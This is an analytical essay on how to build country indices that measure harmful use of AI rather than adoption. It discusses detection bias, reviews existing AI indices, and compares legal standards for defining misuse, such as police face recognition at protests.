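# Country indices of AI misuse: measuring harmful use and not just adoption

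## What a misuse index has to separate

A country index of AI misuse scores countries by how much harmful use of AI occurs in them. Misuse here means any use of an AI system that breaches a stated legal or human-rights standard. A gang that clones a voice to defraud someone's parents is misusing AI, and a police force that runs face recognition on a peaceful march may be too. Several organisations already compare countries on AI, but most measure technology, readiness or policy, and a country can score high on all three without misusing AI. Misuse is harder to measure, partly because the people responsible tend to hide it, and partly because a country with a lot of AI will have more good and bad uses of it.

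An indicator is one measured quantity, such as the number of court rulings against police use of face recognition. An index combines several indicators into one set of country scores. In their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the European Commission and the OECD say that an index should rest on an underlying model, and they reserve the method for concepts too broad for any single indicator, such as competitiveness. The concept an index is meant to measure is called its construct, as distinct from the data used to measure it. The World Bank describes a long-running example in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025). One of its six constructs is control of corruption, which nobody can observe directly, so the Bank combines what households, firms and experts report about governance. The indicators draw on 35 data sources and cover more than 200 economies.

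The handbook recommends composite scores as a way to start a discussion, but many people use them for much more. Cooley and Snyder (2015), in *Rank Has Its Privileges*, counted some 95 country ratings that attract media attention worldwide, and found that officials, activists, scholars and journalists all rely on them, as do companies deciding where it is safe to do business. Some scores also influence credit ratings and aid. The three big credit-rating agencies rely heavily on the World Bank's governance scores when they rate a government's debt, according to Kelly, Dominello and Paik (2025), who propose a replacement in *A Global Trust Index for Sovereign & Sub-Sovereign Assessments*. Under the *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) of the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a United States aid agency, a country passes if it clears at least 11 of 22 indicators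 from outside bodies, including personal freedom and either control of corruption or government accountability. The agency's board still applies its own judgement, but a country that fails on personal freedom drops out however well it does elsewhere.

Governments also react to rankings when no money depends on them. Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal symposium on such ratings, that the ratings' power comes mostly from repeated public comparison, because governments care about their reputations. When China fell from 80th to 100th place in a corruption ranking in December 2014, its foreign ministry publicly told the publisher to examine its objectivity. A misuse ranking would be at least as unwelcome, so its makers should expect to defend every country's place in it.

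### From capability to harm

Discussions of "AI misuse" tend to conflate capability, adoption, misuse and harm. Capability is what the AI systems available to an actor can do, whether or not anyone uses them. Adoption is acquiring and using those systems for any purpose. Misuse is any such use that breaches the stated standard, and harm is the resulting injury to people.

The Delhi police are an ordinary example. In January 2018 the Delhi High Court directed them to use face recognition to find missing children (Carnegie Endowment, 2020), and they acquired a system that year. In December 2019 The Indian Express revealed that they had also used it to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister. An anonymous senior officer told The Economic Times (*Activists rally against illegal surveillance of CAA protests*) that the police had also used the software to identify "miscreants" at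 protests against a new citizenship law. According to Project Panoptic's *Delhi Police*, a case study by Indian digital-rights campaigners, the police cited the court's decision about missing children when asked for their legal basis, but gave their purpose as police investigation in general.

Delhi's police used the same system to search for a child and later to search a crowd, so an index that records purchases would give Delhi the same score for either use. Measuring capability would not separate the two uses either, because a force can use an inaccurate system against protesters as easily as an accurate one. Project Panoptic quotes the police's own figures, which put the system's accuracy at 2 per cent in 2018 and below 1 per cent the following year.

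Police also put AI to benign use, so an index that counted every police camera as misuse would be wrong. In August 2026 the Chinese newspaper 潇湘晨报 (Xiaoxiang Morning Herald) reported, in *梅姨案运用AI人脸识别找回被拐儿童* (2026), that police on a notorious child-trafficking case had found nine abducted children with the help of AI face recognition, followed by DNA comparison. Its source was Shen Junliang, the father of an abducted child, Shen Cong.

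Whether the Delhi police misused their system depends on the standard applied. Project Panoptic applies the Indian Supreme Court's test for intrusions on privacy, which first requires that a law authorise the intrusion, and finds that none does. The anonymous officer insisted that the force was "not violating privacy". India's home minister told parliament that the software had identified more than 1,900 faces of people inciting violence during the Delhi riots. That number measures use and can't serve as a count of misuse, because some of the identifications may have been proper.

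A misuse index has to say in advance whose standard it will apply, because courts can judge the same case differently. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. The police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, worked out who he was, and arrested him a week later at an underground station. He says they told him that face-recognition cameras had identified him. The Russian courts treated the case as routine: a Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros) for failing to give notice of his protest, and a higher court upheld the conviction. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights.

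Counting the people harmed is a poor substitute for counting misuses, partly because some harm is hard to record. Glukhin's arrest and fine are easy to document, but the court also pointed to a chilling effect. People who hear of such a case may stay away from the next protest, and no file will list them. Harm can also arise without misuse, as when a lawful search for a robber returns the wrong face and the police detain an innocent man. And a force that scans a peaceful march may breach the standard even if it matches nobody and causes no visible injury.

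### Governments, criminals and companies

Police forces are only one kind of actor. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) describe how quickly the use of AI for control has spread among governments. They write that its main users in 2021 were a small number of repressive states, with China at the forefront, but that costs have since fallen and much poorer governments can now afford the same tools. They cite a measure of digital repression on which the average country score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they attribute a large part of the rise to AI. That may well be right, but the measure also covers internet shutdowns, which don't require AI, so it cannot serve as a measure of AI misuse. They also point out that activists use the same technologies to organise and to expose corruption, which is one more reason to keep adoption out of a misuse score.

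Criminal misuse of AI leaves different evidence from state misuse. A fraudster needs only an ordinary subscription, not a procurement contract, so there is no obvious list of deployments to count. He may also live in one country and defraud people in another, in which case the index must decide which country to count the crime against. Fraud victims complain, and the police generally want to hear from them, so a competent state will tend to produce more reports of AI crime. When the state misuses AI, the body that would normally investigate is the suspect, and a competent state may be better at hiding it. Adding the two kinds of report together would mix numbers that state capacity pushes in opposite directions.

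Companies are hard to score because they both use AI and sell it. In DW's *Indian protesters fear facial recognition* (2020), a co-founder of Innefu, which supplies the Delhi police with face-recognition software, defends its use by asking whether an officer attacked by stone-throwers has no right to film and identify them. If the police misuse the software, it is unclear how much of the misuse to attribute to the seller, especially when the seller is foreign. Cooley and Snyder similarly complain that the best-known corruption ranking emphasizes bribery inside a country and plays down the role of foreign banks that help move the money. A misuse index would repeat this mistake if it scored only the country where the software is used. It would be sensible to publish separate scores for governments, criminals and companies, and to state whether each score is assigned to the actor's country or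 the victim's.

### What a count of reported cases contains

The most natural indicator of misuse is the number of documented cases, meaning those a reviewer can check in a public source. That number is the product of three quantities.

expected reported cases = deployments × misuse rate × probability of detection

Deployments are the systems in use. The misuse rate is the share of deployments that somebody misuses in a given period, and the probability of detection is the chance that a misuse appears in a public source. "Expected" means average, since chance will push the count up or down in any one year. The formula assumes that no report is false and that each misused deployment counts once.

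| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000 | 200 |
| Misuse rate | 2% | 20% |
| Actual misuses | 20 | 40 |
| Probability of detection | 50% | 10% |
| Expected reports | 10 | 4 |
| Reports per deployment | 1% | 2% |

Raw counts show two and a half times as many misuses in X as in Y, when Y actually has twice as many as X. Dividing by deployments adjusts for X having bought more systems and puts the countries in the right order, but it shows Y's misuse rate as only twice X's, when the true rate is ten times X's.

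Dividing reports by deployments removes the effect of adoption but not of detection, because the result equals the misuse rate times the probability of detection. Y's misuse rate is ten times X's, but its probability of detection is one fifth of X's, so it has only twice as many reports per deployment. This error is called detection bias, and it arises because misuse is more likely to come to light in some countries than in others. It will usually improve the scores of the countries that least deserve it, since a government that controls the press and the courts can lower detection directly. Even in India, which has many newspapers, the government did not acknowledge using face recognition in this way until The Indian Express reported it.

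Suppose a researcher knows the number of deployments and reports in each country but not the share of misuse that is detected. X's 10 reports from 1,000 deployments are compatible with any misuse rate from 1 per cent (if every misuse is detected) to 100 per cent. For Y the range is 2 per cent to 100 per cent. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the researcher cannot tell which country has the higher misuse rate. An outside estimate of detection would narrow the ranges, but any error in it would also distort the misuse estimate. If the researcher puts Y's detection at 20 per cent when it is really 10, the estimate of Y's misuses falls from 40 to 20, the same number as X's.

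The same problem distorts trends over time. Suppose Y elects a better government, which halves the misuse rate to 10 per cent and frees the press, so that detection rises to 50 per cent. Misuses fall from 40 to 20, but reports rise from 4 to 10. Y would look worse in a ranking based on reports, even though misuse had halved. Delay also distorts scores. Almost four years passed between Glukhin's arrest and the Strasbourg judgment, so an index that counted only court-confirmed misuse would have recorded nothing against Moscow in 2019, and the score would have needed revising later.

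Validity is the degree to which a score measures its construct. The raw report count has poor validity as a measure of total misuse because it ranks X above Y when Y has twice as much. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements give the same result. The count could be highly reliable and still have poor validity, since two teams reading the same newspapers could both arrive at 10 and 4 every time.

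### Total misuse and the rate of misuse

In the example Y is worse on both the total and the rate, but the two measures can rank countries differently. If X grew to 5,000 deployments and kept its misuse rate at 2 per cent, it would have 100 misuses to Y's 40, although Y's systems would still be ten times as likely to be misused. The total is the right figure for finding where most misuse takes place, perhaps to decide where to send lawyers, while the rate is better for judging how well a country controls the AI it has. The total rises with adoption even if nobody behaves any worse, so a ranking by totals will look a lot like a ranking by adoption. Such a ranking is sound if the publisher says plainly that the score is a total, but it misleads readers who take the score as a measure of conduct.

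The rate also has a weakness, because it depends on what counts as one deployment. Moscow had more than 3,000 cameras with live face recognition in September 2017 and about 175,000 three years later. If each camera is a deployment, the denominator grew more than fiftyfold, and the misuse rate would have fallen sharply even if the police had misused the system as often as before. If the whole city network is one deployment, the rate reaches 100 per cent with Glukhin's case and cannot rise with any further misuse. Delhi used a single purchase both to look for children and to watch protesters, so neither "misused" nor "not misused" describes it well.

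Individual searches would make a better unit, since misuse is a kind of use, and a search for a child and a search of a crowd would then count separately. But counting them requires logs of who searched for whom and why, and even coarser facts are hard to find. The Carnegie Endowment's index of AI surveillance covers 176 countries and by design does not distinguish lawful from unlawful use. Its creator, Feldstein, wrote in the accompanying paper, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), that information on where governments deploy these tools and how they use them is scarce. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, argues in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the index misjudges how much more surveillance China uses than Western democracies do. If IPVM is right, the best-known attempt to record adoption does not yet provide a usable denominator for a misuse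 rate.

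## What existing country indices of AI count

Carnegie's index records something that police can abuse, but most country indices of AI record things further from misuse, such as investment, computing power or laws. The World Economic Forum notes in *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) that some emphasise innovation and investment while others assess ethics, governance or skills. Their titles don't reliably show what they measure. In one index of AI governance, for example, a quarter of the score comes from the size of a country's AI sector.

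### Investment, readiness and usage

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a large annual collection of AI statistics, most recently the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The figures include private investment in AI and the number of newly funded AI companies in each country. A companion website, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, lets users compare countries according to their own priorities. In 2022, it covered up to 29 countries and 23 indicators (Stanford HAI, *Announcing the 2022 AI Index Report*, 2022). Investment figures of this kind count a dollar the same whether it goes to a company that reads X-rays or one that helps police identify protesters.

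In the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) scored 195 governments on 69 indicators, in areas ranging from policy and infrastructure to the government's own adoption of AI. Their question is about ability: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They write that their measures also capture whether a government upholds people's rights while it pursues those benefits, but the index combines the rights measures with computing capacity and skills in one total, so a country's rank doesn't show how well its government upholds rights.

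China rose from 23rd place in 2024 to 8th in 2025 in Oxford Insights' AI readiness index. The ranking doesn't measure how Chinese police use AI, and the rise may not mean that China became readier, because Oxford Insights changed both what the index measures and its indicators in 2025. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. Iida and colleagues think China should probably rank even higher, since outsiders get little information about its government's AI projects. Secrecy lowers a country's score in a readiness index because researchers can't give credit for systems they don't know about. In a misuse index, detection bias would make a secretive country look better, because researchers would miss some of its misuse.

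The International Monetary Fund's 2024 AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies. It combines existing statistics on digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation, and regulation. These conditions help an economy use AI well, but most of them would also help skilled fraudsters use it.

Two AI companies come closer to recording actual use. Microsoft estimates the share of each country's working-age population that uses generative AI, starting from data on its own products. Anthropic divides a country's share of all use of its Claude models by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 2 means twice the use expected from population alone. Both series began in 2025. Anthropic also sorts conversations by task, such as coding or education, which gives some indication of purpose, but a salesman and a swindler who ask for help with a persuasive email may be counted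 under the same task. Anthropic's figures also leave out countries where it does not offer Claude, including China, and neither company's figures would include a police force's use of face-recognition cameras.

### Laws and policies

Governance indices mostly count documents. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from a group of research institutes in Beijing, scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, up from 14 countries in the first edition a year earlier. The indicators are grouped into four "pillars", whose scores are averaged. One pillar is AI development, which includes publications, patents, data centres and private investment. A country can therefore raise its governance score by building data centres. Zeng, Lu and colleagues intended something like this, since they hold that governance should match a country's level of development,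 but it means the total score can't be used to tell governance and development apart.

Another pillar covers governance instruments, mostly through yes-or-no questions that researchers answer from public documents. A country gets 100 points if it has a national AI strategy and 0 otherwise. All 40 countries have one, so this indicator no longer distinguishes between them. A general AI law earns 100 points once it is in force and 50 while it is a published draft. South Korea also got 50 because it had passed its law but not yet implemented it.

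Scores of this kind can rise or fall a lot without any change in how people use AI. China overtook the United States for first place in 2025, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to looser policy on AI legislation, such as the repeal of an executive order on AI safety. The indicator would have fallen just as far if the repeal had changed nothing in practice, though it may well have changed how some agencies behaved.

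The AI and Democratic Values Index, published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), comes closer to judging conduct because it ranks countries on their practices as well as their policies. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023) announced an edition covering 75 countries, with Canada, Japan, South Korea and Colombia at the top. CAIDP has since added a measure for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and Zeng and colleagues describe the revised index as putting more emphasis on laws and institutions. If so, it has moved away from what a misuse index needs, because a government should not get credit for signing a treaty that it then ignores.

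A country with few AI systems can have excellent rules for them, so a high governance score does not imply much use of AI either. In *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index*, Whitehead (2026) gives this warning about Nigeria, which ranks 38th among 135 countries on the Global Index on Responsible AI.

### Rights online

Freedom on the Net, an annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House, measures what happens to people. Under Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, each country gets up to 100 points on 21 questions, with more points meaning more freedom. Researchers ask, for example, whether the authorities jail people for what they post. Under the survey's standard, governments may restrict some rights, but only where this is necessary and proportionate. Unlike the readiness and governance indices, the survey has a stated standard for conduct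 and a score that depends on whether governments meet it.

The evidence has become thinner, however. Until 2025, Freedom House invited an outside researcher or organisation to write a full report on each country and draft its scores, which were then reviewed at a regional meeting. Because of budget cuts, its own staff took over the research and scoring, with outside experts checking the scores for most countries. The 2026 edition, which Vesteinsson (2026) presents in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, covers June 2025 to May 2026. It includes only 38 countries, because Freedom House paused work on another 34.

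For a misuse index, the bigger problem is that the score does not separate AI from the other things a government does online. Iran had the year's largest decline. Its authorities cut most of the population off from the internet for about 88 days, after an earlier 20-day shutdown during protests. Such shutdowns count against a country here, as they do in indices of digital repression, including those that draw on V-Dem, an academic project that surveys experts about democracy.

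A case from Mexico shows how hard it can be to separate misuse of AI from other abuses, even when AI is involved. The state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to imitate someone's face or voice with AI without permission. In May 2026, Vesteinsson reports, the authorities used the law to arrest two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a local gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said that the video was AI-generated. If he was right, the gang may have misused AI. The authorities appear to have abused a law about AI, which is bad for freedom online but is not itself a misuse of AI. A misuse index would therefore have to leave out the arrests, though a survey of internet freedom can rightly mark the state down for them.

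### Carnegie's index of AI surveillance

Carnegie's AI Global Surveillance Index is narrower than any of these and closer to the kind of AI that worries human-rights lawyers. It records which types of AI surveillance, if any, each government has. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019) describes the first edition, for which one full-time researcher and some volunteers reviewed news articles, company documents, academic papers and NGO reports, country by country. They ranked major international newspapers and magazines as the most reliable sources, followed by large national media, and accepted blogs and other web pages only when several sources agreed.

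Feldstein's index of AI surveillance began with three categories. A "safe city" is a platform that feeds cameras and other sensors across a city into a command centre. Facial recognition matches faces against a database of images. Smart policing uses software to search police data for suspects or patterns of crime. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022), the most recent full release, added automated surveillance of social media. It excludes cameras in private malls and hospitals, face recognition on personal phones, and the automated gates at airport borders.

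| | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Smart or safe city | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | Not a category | 38 |

In Feldstein's index, the share of countries with AI surveillance rose from 43 to 54 per cent in under three years. Much of this increase is probably real, since the counts went up in all three original categories. But the 2022 edition also covers "big data" surveillance, and a country can now enter the index on social media surveillance alone. The sources go back as far as 2012, and Feldstein concedes that it is nearly impossible to tell which systems a government is using in a given year. Some of the increase may therefore reflect changes in what was counted or documented rather than wider use.

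The index gives each country a tick or a blank for each category and does not grade how much surveillance there is. Feldstein chose not to grade because he thought that, with so little information, any grading would bring in a lot of researcher bias. That seems reasonable, but it means that a country where one city has a modest face-recognition system gets the same tick as China. A blank is also ambiguous. The team left out countries such as Belarus, Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan, where there was some anecdotal evidence of AI surveillance but too little that it could verify. In the published index, they looked the same as countries with no AI surveillance.

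The index does not show whether governments use these systems lawfully, and Feldstein writes that its entries are "not specifically tied to harmful outcomes". He sets out tests from human-rights law, such as whether surveillance is necessary and proportionate, but does not apply them country by country because too much of what governments do is hidden. The 2022 edition repeats the warning about lawfulness.

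### What a ranking of these figures would suggest

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* explains that the index's 2019 edition sorted countries into four types of regime by averaging three existing democracy ratings. In that edition, 51 per cent of liberal democracies had AI surveillance, against 37 per cent of closed autocracies, which are dictatorships without meaningful elections. An October 2026 analysis of the index's data found facial recognition in 95 per cent of liberal democracies and smart policing in 91 per cent. It found social media surveillance in 62 per cent of closed autocracies and 41 per cent of liberal democracies.

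These figures do not record what the police did with the technology. If they were treated as measures of abuse, the first two would make liberal democracies about the worst offenders in the world, since no group of countries could score much above 95 per cent, while the social media figure would make closed autocracies look worse. The ranking would depend on which technology was chosen.

The figures are unreliable even as a measure of which countries have the technology. If every entry in the index is correct but some systems may have been missed, the true share of closed autocracies with social media surveillance could be anywhere from 62 to 100 per cent, and the share of liberal democracies anywhere from 41 to 100. The gap could be much larger than the index shows, if closed autocracies hide more systems, or there could be no gap. For facial recognition in liberal democracies the range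 is only 95 to 100 per cent, but nearly all of them have it, so there is almost no difference between them to rank.

Feldstein calls regime type a poor predictor of which governments will acquire AI surveillance, and argues that the quality of governance matters most for whether they use it repressively. He also thinks autocracies are more prone to abuse it. This is plausible, but it rests on evidence from outside the index, such as a government's record on human rights.

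### IPVM's objections and Feldstein's corrections

IPVM, the video-surveillance publication, objected that some of the index's sources were not about AI. They included case studies from 2009 of simple network cameras that the manufacturer Axis had supplied in China and South Korea. The sources for Canada included an article about shopping malls testing face recognition and a page about a city that wanted to detect leaking water pipes. IPVM also argued that a list of 75 countries was far too short, because the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision was selling AI cameras in virtually every country.

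Feldstein accepted several of these points. He removed the mall, which a private developer ran, and the Axis material. He explained that the water-pipe source had only ever been background. It was labelled "smart city" in his public library of sources, and an item with only that label did not count towards a country's entry. He renamed the label "smart city (non-surveillance)" to make this clear. He did not change his position on Hikvision, because he wanted to record large-scale government use. He wrote that a few cameras at one police department are not very informative, unlike a thousand face-recognition cameras linked to a command centre in a capital.

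The distinction is fair, but the ticks do not show it. A government gets the same entry whether it has just enough surveillance to be included or a hundred times as much. This is largely why IPVM found the comparison between China and Western democracies so misleading. IPVM also argued that Huawei and IBM came out near the top of the index's company rankings largely because they had documented their city projects better than their competitors. The same criticism applies to countries, because a government that publishes its contracts would stand out too.

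To the index's credit, IPVM could find the errors because Feldstein had put his sources online, and he could correct them one by one. A misuse index would need to be at least this open, because its entries would be accusations.

### Incidents as a mark against a country

AGILE goes further than Carnegie by counting something like harm. Its "AI risk exposure" indicator uses the number of AI incidents recorded in a country, which Zeng and colleagues take from four sources, including the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. More incidents mean a lower score. Half of the indicator is the raw total and half is the total relative to GDP.

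The indicator matters more than one might expect from its being one of 43. Risk exposure is one of only two parts of its pillar, while AI legislation is one of seven parts of another. Since AGILE averages at each level, the weights in the final score are:

incidents = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8

raw total of incidents = 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16

AI legislation = 1/4 × 1/7 = 1/28

In an index of AI governance, the incident count has three and a half times the weight of all AI legislation. Even the raw total, which isn't adjusted for country size, has more weight than the legislation.

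Scoring countries partly on their total number of incidents works against those with large AI industries. The United States accounted for 31 per cent of recorded incidents in 2023 and 27 per cent in 2024. AGILE averages a country's score for total incidents with its score for incidents relative to GDP, and higher scores are worse. A country with the maximum of 100 on the first and a better-than-average 40 on the second therefore gets a risk score of 70. Leaving aside a final rescaling, this puts the country 3.75 points lower in the overall index than if AGILE had used the GDP ratio alone, which is a substantial loss when the whole middle tier of countries lies between 50 and 60. The same country gains points in the development pillar for the research and investment that helped to produce the incidents, so having a large AI sector both raises and lowers its overall score.

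Dividing by GDP does not correct for differences in AI use, because a rich country may use less AI than a poorer one. It does not correct for differences in detection either. Richer countries score higher than poorer ones on AGILE's measure of general governance, but they average 71 on the pillar that combines this measure with risk exposure, while poorer countries average 72. Zeng and colleagues attribute this slight lead partly to poorer countries' lower exposure to AI risk. They may be right, but a country with few journalists writing about AI would get the same advantage.

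AGILE's indicator also mixes accidents with misuse, because incidents include both. One of the most frequent topics in the OECD's records is robustness and digital security, which can include systems that simply failed.

The table sets out what each index records about individual countries.

| Index | What it counts | Records purpose? | Records harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Research, investment and other AI activity | No | No |
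| Government AI Readiness Index | Government policy, infrastructure, adoption and safeguards | No | No |
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | Economic and legal conditions for using AI | No | No |
| Microsoft usage data | Share of people who use generative AI | No | No |
| Anthropic usage data | Use of Claude relative to population | Type of task only | No |
| AGILE Index | AI development, policy documents, public attitudes and incidents | No | Partly, through incident reports |
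| AI and Democratic Values Index | National AI policies and practices | Partly, where it judges practices | No |
| Freedom on the Net | Points for freedom online | Yes, but not for AI separately | Yes, with or without AI |
| AI Global Surveillance Index | Presence of each type of AI surveillance | No | No |

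## Defining misuse so that coders can apply the definition

None of these indices has a rule for deciding whether, for example, a news report about police cameras at a march describes misuse of AI. Such a rule is hard to write because people who oppose "AI misuse" may still disagree about most actual cases. Political scientists call the people who apply such rules coders, and a good rule should lead two coders with the same evidence to roughly the same answer.

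### From a contested idea to a score

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels that lead from an idea to a number. The background concept is the range of meanings people give a word such as "democracy" or "misuse". A research team chooses one of those meanings and defines it explicitly to form the systematised concept. The team then writes scoring procedures, or indicators, and coders apply them to countries to produce scores.

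For AI misuse, the background concept includes cloned voices, face recognition at marches, automated propaganda and, for some people, any police use of face recognition. A team might define misuse as "use of an AI system by a public authority in breach of human-rights law". One indicator could be the number of police operations in a year that used face recognition at a peaceful march without legal authority. If coders find three such operations in a country, its score on this indicator is 3.

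The team may also have to use cases to correct its indicators. Suppose a coder finds a police force that films a march and matches the faces a week later. If the indicator covers only live face scanning, it is narrower than the definition, and the team should widen it.

Adcock and Collier also want researchers to keep disputes about measurement separate from disputes about concepts. If a government says its police never switched the cameras on, it is disputing the score, and better evidence could prove it right. But evidence about the cameras can't settle the matter if the government objects that scanning marches is ordinary police work, because that is a dispute about the definition. Validity concerns only whether the scores capture the chosen definition, so the publisher of a misuse index has to defend the definition separately. The definition needs more than one sentence because coders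 also need to know what falls just outside it, such as accidents and internet shutdowns that involve no AI.

### The human-rights test

Human-rights law lets governments restrict some rights, including privacy and peaceful assembly, if the restriction meets four conditions. A law must authorise the restriction (legality). The restriction must serve an accepted purpose, such as public safety (legitimate aim), and be needed for that purpose (necessity). Its damage to people's rights must not outweigh its benefit (proportionality).

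Coders can and should answer each part separately, because a single "misuse: yes" would not show how the answers differ. In the case of Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow protester with the cardboard figure, the European Court of Human Rights was prepared to accept that the Russian police had a legitimate aim, the prevention of crime. But it had strong doubts about the quality of the law they relied on, and it found that using face recognition against a peaceful lone protester was not necessary in a democratic society.

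The test binds governments, so it doesn't help much with a gang that clones voices. For criminals, an index would need to use ordinary laws against fraud, extortion and similar crimes, which is another reason to score them separately. The test also works best on one restriction at a time. A government could introduce twenty modest surveillance measures that are each defensible but together cover everyone. Coders also often lack the facts they need, such as whether the police could have used a less intrusive method. Even with the facts, two careful coders may disagree about proportionality.

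A government that cites national security meets part of this test, because national security is a legitimate aim. It must still show that a law authorised the measure and that the measure was necessary. Some governments will say that their evidence is secret. Coders should record these cases as "unproven", because secrecy doesn't prove abuse, but accepting secret evidence as proof of necessity would let every government pass by claiming to have some. Other governments will reject the standard itself, or at least the court that applies it. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022.

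### The practices that the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists banned practices, which coders can apply more easily than a principle such as proportionality. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended this July, with ten entries. The Act bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities and so causes significant harm. It also bans certain kinds of social scoring, predicting crime from profiling alone, and building face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

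The two new entries cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), these bans took effect on 2 December.

The remaining entry concerns live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, although in an emergency the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. Coders can check for the approval and the assessment instead of arguing about what proportionality requires.

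The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, also separates capability from misuse. The ban on intimate images should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. A company breaches the ban by supplying a system that it intends for making such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaches it only by using a system for the purpose of producing them, so accidental output does not count. An index could use almost the same division, recording separately what a system can do, how a company supplies it and what somebody uses it for.

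However, Article 5 is a poor definition of misuse for a worldwide index. The Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A use that fits this exclusion would therefore not count as misuse, whereas under the human-rights test the government would still have to defend it. The police ban also covers only live recognition, so it does not cover matching a protester's photograph against a database afterwards, although other parts of the Act regulate that practice. Finally, the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate at home is probably outside the ban, though he may well be committing a crime.

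EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, objects that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home, and it thinks legislators rushed the new bans through the wrong procedure (EDRi 2026). Governments outside Europe have a more basic objection, that Article 5 is EU law and not their own.

The list will also keep changing. Making an intimate image of the banned kind did not breach Article 5 on 1 December 2026 but may have done so on 3 December. An index that followed each amendment would show misuse rising when only the law had changed. Index makers should apply one version of the definition to every year and recode the old cases whenever they revise it.

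### "Authoritarian use"

The London charity Privacy International wants a wider standard than either of these. Its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026), published on 12 October, covers face recognition, social media monitoring, the extraction of data from phones, mass interception and spyware. The charity writes that authoritarian use "goes beyond the unlawful use or abuse" of technology. It defines such use by its results, which include the erosion of the rule of law, significant social and political control, and surveillance that people come to accept as normal. Both democracies and autocracies can use technology in this way. The chapter on face recognition, for example, has sections on Brazil, on Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and on the United Kingdom.

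This standard covers important cases that a legal test can miss, because a parliament can legalise very intrusive surveillance and many small measures can add up to a lot of control. But it describes the results of whole systems over several years, so it is unclear how a coder should treat a police operation that lasts one afternoon, or how much "normalisation" is enough. The report also leaves out fraudsters, and much of what it covers needs no AI.

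The charity's finding that some technologies are too intrusive by design for anyone to use is a bigger difficulty for an index that tries to separate misuse from adoption. Amnesty International (2026) goes further, calling one of them, face recognition, "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". This may be the right moral view, but an index that adopted it would count every deployment of face recognition as misuse, so its counts of misuse and deployment would be the same. Police forces that use the technology to look for missing children would object, and so would most governments that own it.

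| Standard | What it includes | What it misses | Effect of a security justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-rights test | Government restrictions that fail any of four parts | Private crime; the combined effect of many small measures | Supplies a legitimate aim, but the other parts still apply |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Ten listed practices | Later matching of recorded faces, exports, private individuals | Removes purely national-security uses altogether |
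| Privacy International's "authoritarian use" | State surveillance and control, lawful or not | Criminals and many uses of AI outside surveillance | No stated exemption |

Coders applying these standards to Hungarian law would reach different results. Amnesty reports that legal changes there allow the use of face recognition to target Pride marchers. Having a national law may satisfy the legality requirement, but the police would find it hard to show that identifying peaceful marchers was necessary. Article 5 prohibits live recognition in this case, because attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes that justify it, but the prohibition does not cover matching photographs the next day. The Hungarian law easily falls under Privacy International's standard, since the law's purpose is to control a minority's protests.

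The human-rights test seems the best definition for governments. It applies outside Europe, covers national security uses, and does not treat every deployment as misuse. Coders could use the conditions in Article 5 as factual prompts when they judge necessity and safeguards. They could also record whether a case counts as misuse under a stricter standard, such as Amnesty's, so that readers who prefer that standard can count cases themselves.

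### Asking about capacity and practice separately

The Digital Society Project, which surveys country experts through V-Dem, has the closest precedent for separating what a government can do from what it does. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) lists the project's questions. For internet shutdowns, experts answer one question on the government's capacity and another on its practice.

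- Capacity: whether or not it ever uses it, has the government got "the technical capacity to actively shut down domestic access to the Internet"?
- Practice: "How often does the government shut down domestic access to the Internet?"

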